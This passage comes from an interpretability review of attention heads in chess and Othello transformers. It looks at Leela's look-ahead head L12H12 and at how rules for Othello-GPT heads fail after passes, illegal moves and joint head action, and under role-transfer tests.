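A head's importance can depend on an input other than the board position. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* examines knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, in a network that takes a player's rating as an input. When the rating is higher, the heads whose removal most affects these moves are in deeper layers, even though the network's weights stay the same.

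### From a future move to the present one

Heads that connect the squares of future moves are the hardest to describe with a rule. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it there, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Knowing about the rook move helps in choosing the knight move.

For each of roughly 22,500 puzzles, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that Leela's top move changed but a much weaker network's predictions hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activity of one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board. If this lowered the odds of the correct move, the replaced activity contained information Leela needed.

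In layer 10, replacing the activity on the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55. The square where the opponent's reply lands had no comparable effect of its own.

Copying the output of L12H12 in the same way had by far the largest average effect of any single head. In the example, this head can carry information from h4 to g6. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the weight connecting the first move's landing square to the third's was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights. In the earlier ablation, removing this one weight did more damage than removing all the others, which supports the view that the head carries information from the first landing square to the third.

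But that result depends on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved. In the remaining 17%, removing the other 4,095 weights had the larger effect. L12H12 may do something else in these positions, although it also matters less there.

### L12H12 in longer puzzles

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which of the three moves land on the same square. In type 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the example with g6 and h4. In type 123, all three squares differ. The same network relies strongly on L12H12 in puzzles of type 112 and much less in the others. No single head stands out in types 122 and 123.

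Cruz also looked at lines of five and seven moves. In type 11223, the third and fourth moves land on the same square and the fifth on a new one, so the end of the line repeats the pattern of 112. Here L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. Cruz proposes that the head responds to this pattern wherever it occurs in the line. The head has only a small effect for the seventh move, which seems to be close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

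Type 12334 is one exception. Its pattern occurs at the end, so the fifth move's square should matter most, but the head mostly connects the third move to the first. Cruz also developed the hypothesis from the same groups of puzzles that support it, and some of these groups are small, with a minimum of 50 puzzles. New puzzles would provide a stronger test.

Other heads seem to divide the work:

| Head | What it seems to do | Where it matters most |
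|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | Carries information from later moves to the first | Lines that end in checkmate |
| L12H17 | Carries information from the third move to the first | Five-move lines without checkmate |
| L13H3 | The same, but with a weaker effect | Some five-move lines |
| L11H10 and L11H13 | Unclear | Lines where the first three moves land on one square |

The rules for these heads are less certain than they may appear in the table. Cruz describes L12H17 as responding when the fourth and fifth moves land on different squares, but also lists type 11222, where they land on the same square, among the puzzles in which the head matters a lot. For L11H10 and L11H13, replacing their outputs with those from an altered board has a clear effect, but removing individual attention weights between the squares of the moves has very little.

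A rule for L12H12 might be "from the square where the first move lands, attend to the square where the third move lands, if the opponent's reply is a capture on the first square". This is short, but applying it to a new position requires the best line, which has to come from a chess engine or the puzzle's solution. The move Leela ranks first isn't a reliable substitute, because in some puzzles where that move is not the correct one, L12H12 still connects the squares of the correct line.

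## When do the rules break down?

The rules based on odd and even distances stop picking out the right player once someone passes. This follows from the rules of Othello, but nobody seems to have measured what the heads do in such games. The evidence for other weak points varies. Researchers have seen two heads share one job in a single game, but have only conjectured that old records of the board cause errors. One set of rules for neurons failed a direct test. For illegal moves, researchers have measured the network's internal state but not its heads. Short rules also do not fully account for the A4 neuron's misfires, the poor fit of the previous colour circuit on some squares, the unclassified heads in the last layers, or the chess heads that change with the position.

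### A pass swaps odd and even

In one short legal game from the original Othello-GPT's starting position, with black discs on D4 and E5, Black and White alternate for eight moves: F4, F3, D6, G4, H4, H5, F2, H3. White's H3 leaves Black without a legal move, so White plays again at C4. The network receives the nine square names in order, with nothing to mark the pass. It is now Black's turn, and the latest position in the sequence is 8, counting from 0.

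| Distance | Move | Played by | Odd-even label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C4 | White | Yours | Yours |
| 1 | H3 | White | Mine | Yours |
| 2 | F2 | Black | Yours | Mine |
| 3 | H5 | White | Mine | Yours |
| 4 | H4 | Black | Yours | Mine |
| 5 | G4 | White | Mine | Yours |
| 6 | D6 | Black | Yours | Mine |
| 7 | F3 | White | Mine | Yours |
| 8 | F4 | Black | Yours | Mine |

All eight moves before the pass have the wrong label. A head that used distance to follow the mine rule perfectly would put all its attention on H3, H5, G4 and F3, none of which Black played.

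The problem starts one position earlier, after H3. White has just moved and moves again, so even the label at distance 0 is wrong. White's only legal moves are C4 and E2, and to predict them the network has to compute from the board that Black has no legal move.

Let $k$ be the number of passes between move $j$ and the move the network is about to predict. The correct version of the rule is then

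$$\text{move } j \text{ is mine} \iff t-j+k \text{ is odd}$$

Without passes, $k$ is always 0, so the odd-even rule holds. A second pass makes $k$ even again for the oldest moves, so the rule labels them correctly again, and only the moves between the two passes stay mislabeled.

A preference for recent moves reduces the error, because moves after the pass alternate as usual. The next table continues the example with no further passes. It shows the share of the odd-even mine rule's weight that goes to moves that really are "mine", for three values of the fall-off factor $r$.

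| Position | $r=1$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 20% | 52% | 90% |
| 12 | 33% | 76% | 99% |
| 14 | 43% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 50% | 94% | almost 100% |

After a pass, a head that strongly favors recent moves recovers once each player has made one or two moves. A head that weights the whole game evenly is still wrong half the time eight moves later, and it would never recover from a late pass because too few moves remain.

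The consequences depend on what the head copies. "This square is not blank" is true whichever player filled it, so a mine-head that attends to the wrong player's moves still delivers correct information, and the yours-heads attend to the moves it misses. Ownership labels, however, depend on whose turn it is. After Black's F2, White was about to play, so the stream at position 6 should record White's discs as "mine". At position 8, Black is about to play, so the same discs are "yours". A yours-head at position 8 attends to position 6, two moves back, and copies its labels unchanged, so it would deliver the wrong owner for every disc recorded there.

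An explicit token for passing would prevent all this, since the pass would take up its own position and the players would keep alternating. The converted version of Othello-GPT that Cao and colleagues used has such a token, which is why Nanda's list has 61 tokens. But the token never appears in their 990,623 random games. When a player has to pass in one of these games, the move list has two moves in a row by the same colour.

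### How often players pass

There seems to be no published count of passes in the 20 million training games, but they must be very rare in the opening. According to Solitaire Laboratory's page *Reversi*, the earliest pass after which play continues comes after eight moves, as in the example. The developers of the Othello program Egaroucid counted all possible move sequences of a given length twice, once counting passes as moves and once not. The two counts are identical up to length 8 and differ by 32 out of about three million at length 9.

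The frequency of passes in whole games has only a loose upper limit. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games and took 56 positions from each, leaving out positions after an illegal move and positions where the player to move had to pass. This left 54,766 of 56,000 positions, so at most 2.2% were passes, or about 1.2 per game. The true figure is lower because some positions were excluded for illegal moves. Even one pass changes the labels at every later position in the game.

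The network as a whole seems to represent whose turn it is correctly, even after a pass. Cao and colleagues replayed each game to determine whose turn it was, then used this to label the squares and train a linear probe. The probe classified 99.4% of squares correctly after layer 5. If the network represented the wrong turn after a pass, the probe would assign nearly every disc to the wrong player, which would misclassify about half of all squares on a half-full board. With an error rate of 0.6%, this could happen in only about 1% of positions. Either few positions come after a pass, or the network usually represents the turn correctly.

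It is still unclear what the heads do after a pass. A first-layer head compares one move and its position with another, but whether a player had to pass depends on the whole board. First-layer heads almost certainly keep following odd and even distances after a pass, and later layers would have to correct the result. Heads in later layers could read the correct turn from the residual stream and shift their attention. In games without passes, heads that follow distance and heads that follow the turn produce the same table.

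### Two heads and one feature

Describing each head with its own rule works only if each head does a separate job. He et al. found an exception when they traced how their 6-layer model recognises a flipped disc. Three dictionary features bring in the discs from moves 6, 7 and 8. Head L0H7 activates two of them on its own, but L0H6 and L0H7 activate the third together, which He et al. call attention superposition.

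The same example is also a problem for the mine and yours rules. Moves 6 and 8 are White's and move 7 is Black's, yet L0H7 contributes to the features for all three. The head seems to use information from both players' moves, so neither rule would describe its attention in this game.

Suppose two heads have the same OV circuit, written as one matrix $W$, and attention tables $A$ and $B$. Their joint output is

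$$AXW + BXW = (A+B)\,XW$$

Only the sum of the tables affects the rest of the network. One head could attend to distances 1, 5 and 9 and the other to distances 3, 7 and 11. Neither would look much like a mine-head, but together they would have the same effect as one. Two perfect mine-heads with opposite OV circuits would cancel each other out, so the rules for both could be accurate even though the heads have no combined effect.

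When heads act together, the importance of each one can also be hidden. Suppose a feature needs an input of at least 1 to become active, and each of two heads supplies 0.6. Removing either head switches the feature off, even though neither could switch it on alone.

It is unclear how often heads act jointly. He and colleagues observed it once, in one game. In their layer 2 example from the same model, a single head supplied nearly all of each contribution. In a different network, three first-layer heads in the circuit around the A4 neuron together indicate whether B4 is filled, which looks like another case of joint action. Two or three traced examples can show that joint action happens, but they are too few to estimate how many single-head rules it undermines.

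### Outdated boards

Attention heads can copy outdated records of the board, which newer information usually corrects. He et al. conjecture that this correction sometimes fails and the outdated record then causes a wrong prediction.

With the made-up weights in the D3 example, D3 comes out as the correct colour only if the extra weight for a flip, $\beta$, is greater than 2. If $\beta$ were 1, it would come out as white when it was really black.

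He and colleagues did not test the conjecture and left the search for features that cause bad predictions to future work. A test would have to trace actual errors back to particular old records.

Li and colleagues grouped squares by how long each had been in its current state and measured how accurately nonlinear probes could read them. Probes of moderate size were most accurate when the state had lasted for an intermediate time. Li and colleagues infer that the network takes time to register a change and later begins to lose the information. Outdated records would cause such a delay. But these probes had to read black and white rather than "mine" and "yours", so part of the pattern may come from the difficulty of that task.

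The second result comes from an intervention by Li and colleagues. In one example, they changed the owner of C4 in the network's record at the latest position, in the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. When they repeated the change in later layers, the network eventually stopped undoing it. They point out that later layers also use the boards recorded at earlier positions, which they had not changed. Those older records were correct here, but the same reliance on them would cause errors after a real flip. However, the heads may not have made the correction, because other traces of the original disc remained in the same stream.

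### Neurons for single flips

The clearest failure of a plausible rule concerns MLP neurons. The project that proposed the previous colour circuit also tried to explain how Othello-GPT computes which discs to flip, and its initial evidence looked good. In the D3 example, neuron L1N1411 writes most of the signal that the disc has flipped. Its weights suggest that it responds when a player places a disc on F5, G6 or H7 and captures the diagonal row as far as C2. Other neurons had similar weights, and in two randomly chosen situations a single neuron of this kind caused the flip.

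The hypothesis was that each possible capture has its own small group of neurons. A rule consisted of three things: the square at the far end of the row, which already belongs to the player who has just moved, the direction, and the number of discs in between, from one to six. The test then had three steps:

1. For every pair of a rule and a neuron, compare the neuron's average activity over 10,000 games when the rule applies with its activity when it doesn't. If the difference is above 0.17, assign the neuron to the rule.
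2. For a given move, work out which rules apply. Leave the neurons assigned to them alone and set all other neurons to their average activity.
3. Check whether a probe for flipped discs still gives the same answer as in the unaltered network, counting only squares where that layer changes the answer.

The threshold comes from the neurons' activation function, whose lowest value is about −0.17. A neuron's average activity can't be lower than that when the rule doesn't apply, so a difference above 0.17 means its average is positive when the rule applies.

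Keeping the neurons assigned to rules did no better than the baseline of setting every neuron to its average, except in later layers. That improvement is hard to count as a success, because many neurons in those layers belong to some rule, so the experiment left much more of the network intact. Keeping an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would have shown whether the assignments themselves helped.

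The project's write-up describes the result as mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics view, with three caveats. The test covered only one specific set of rules. The criterion for assigning neurons could have been stricter. The code may also have had a bug, since only the L1N1411 example was checked thoroughly, though that example did work. The write-up's lesson is to test a few randomly chosen rules by hand before building a large experiment on them.

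"Mild" seems right. The result counts against the idea that a few neurons with exact rules are enough to flip each disc, but the bag-of-heuristics view doesn't require that. The view's best-documented rule in the early layers, the one for A4, isn't an exact capture rule, and other neurons correct its mistakes. Silencing those neurons would make the network fail even if it were a bag of heuristics. Singh and colleagues replaced only the neurons that their decision trees described well and left the rest running, which may be one reason their experiment worked.

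The failure is also relevant to rules for attention heads. Before the test, the flip rules had readable weights, a few examples that fitted and a favourable numerical score, and most rules for heads in Othello models have no stronger support.

### After an illegal move

Researchers found nearly all the rules in legal games, so it is unclear whether they hold in any others. Cao and colleagues studied how the original Othello-GPT responds to illegal moves, which they sort into three classes:

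- The square is already occupied.
- The square is empty, but the move captures nothing.
- The move would be legal only for the other player.

"Simple Rules for Attention Patterns in Transformers Trained on Board Games" replaces one move in each legal game, between moves 10 and 34, with an illegal move and keeps every other token the same. For comparison, it also replaces that move with a different legal one. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe that also classified the type of violation reached 78%, compared with 25% for guessing.

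They also tried to detect illegal moves without training on labelled examples. The method measures how far the stream's vector changes from one position to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

These steps tend to be shorter around an illegal move than is usual for that stage of the game. The resulting score ranks an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one about 68% of the time. It does better for illegal moves that capture nothing (76%) than for moves to occupied squares (60%). At the threshold that best separates illegal from legal moves, 37% of the legal replacements also count as illegal.

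These experiments show that the residual stream contains information about the violation, which heads in later layers could react to, but they didn't measure attention. A rule with a fixed table predicts that these heads don't react, so it could have a perfect IoU in legal games and still be wrong in games with a violation.

Playing on an occupied square breaks the named-square rule, which depends on D5 being played only once. With the earlier illustrative scores of 10 for D5 and 6 for position 0, if D5 were played twice, a head like L2H5 would give about half its attention to each move. Its output would hardly change, because both moves indicate that D5 is filled.

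A move that is legal only for the other player looks like a pass in the move list. If Black is to play and the next token is a square where only White could capture, the list fits either an illegal move by Black or a second move in a row by White. Games altered to include such moves could therefore show whether a mine-head attends by distance or by player, without a search for natural passes.

Othello-GPT also produces such games itself. When Cao and colleagues sampled each move from the network's own probabilities, 115 of 1,000 games contained an illegal move. This result also makes it unclear how to read their figure of 7.1% for move 58. The main text presents it as the probability of an illegal move at that point, but the appendix describes the same curve as the probability of having made one by then. On the second reading, the average probability per move would be only about 0.13%.

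Li and colleagues also tested unusual boards by editing the network's internal record to show positions that legal play can't reach. Measured against the edited boards, the network's predictions averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. For boards that can occur in legal play, the errors averaged 0.12. The step from a board to its legal moves therefore still works well on boards outside the training data. But the edit supplies a finished board, so the result doesn't show whether the heads could have assembled it from a strange list of moves.

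The training games probably matter too. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues showing that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Most of the games it produced were also invalid when even a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The version trained on random games was much more robust. Nearly all the published rules for attention heads come from models trained on random games, so they may not apply to a model trained on expert play.

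### Simplified models outside the training data

A simplified description can match a network on familiar inputs and fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), whose main result Quirke (2026) summarises in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. They simplified models by keeping only the most important directions in the models' internal vectors or by sorting the vectors into groups. The simplified versions could match the originals on data like the training data and still diverge from them on other kinds of data.

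A rule simplifies even more drastically, since it replaces an attention head's whole QK circuit with a line or two of text. In Othello, passes could create the illusion, because a distance rule could match a head perfectly in games without passes and still fail after the first pass in other games.

Later work found a related problem with descriptions based on single inputs. According to Quirke, a 2025 study by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard showed that scores for the importance of a network's parts vary a lot from one input to another, so the circuits researchers identify can change with the inputs or the method's settings. The traces from He et al. use a different method, but they also come from single games.

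### What it takes to assign a role

A claim about a head's role can be wrong even if the head matters and its output contains the expected information. Quirke tested such claims in three language models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2) using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times.

For each task, Quirke first looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on that task more than on any other. Quirke then checked whether a simple classifier could read the task from these heads' output, and whether restoring a head's original output repaired the damage. The last and hardest test was to move a head's output into a different question. If a head carries the instruction "add", moving its output from an addition question into a subtraction question should push the model towards the sum.

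The table shows the results for clock times in Qwen, where L0H0 was the most important head.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the five selected heads | The log probability of the correct answer falls by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Restore L0H0's output while the model reads the question | Repairs 82% of the damage |
| Move L0H0's output from an addition to a subtraction question | The log probability of the addition answer rises by 1.209 |
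| Control: the source question asks for the same operation as the target | The log probability rises by 1.338 |

The control moves no new operation but has a slightly larger effect than the third row, so L0H0 seems to carry general information about the question it came from. Without the control, the third row would look like a successful transfer of "add". Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests and then went through the transfer test, and all eight failed it.

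Despite these failures, some heads may still carry an operation in a reusable form. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. To check that the method could detect a transfer, Quirke inserted a vector known to carry a task into questions that left the task open, and Qwen's success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But the same vector had no effect when the question clearly specified a different task, as in the transfer test. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, this kind of override worked in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive.

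These are language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the numbers can't be applied to Othello-GPT, but the distinction between kinds of evidence can. Comparing tables is enough to check a claim about an attention pattern, such as "this head attends to my moves", but the pattern can't establish a claim about the head's role, such as "this head keeps track of my discs". Researchers have L2H5's attention pattern, its weights and a probe reading of its output, but no published test removes the head or moves its output into another game.

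The rule for first-move heads predicts well where they attend, but the heads may contribute little. Cao and colleagues report that after layer 5 the residual stream's vector at position 0 has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 at every other position, and they describe the position as an attention sink. They don't report which heads attend to it, but the finding fits the earlier suspicion about first-move heads.
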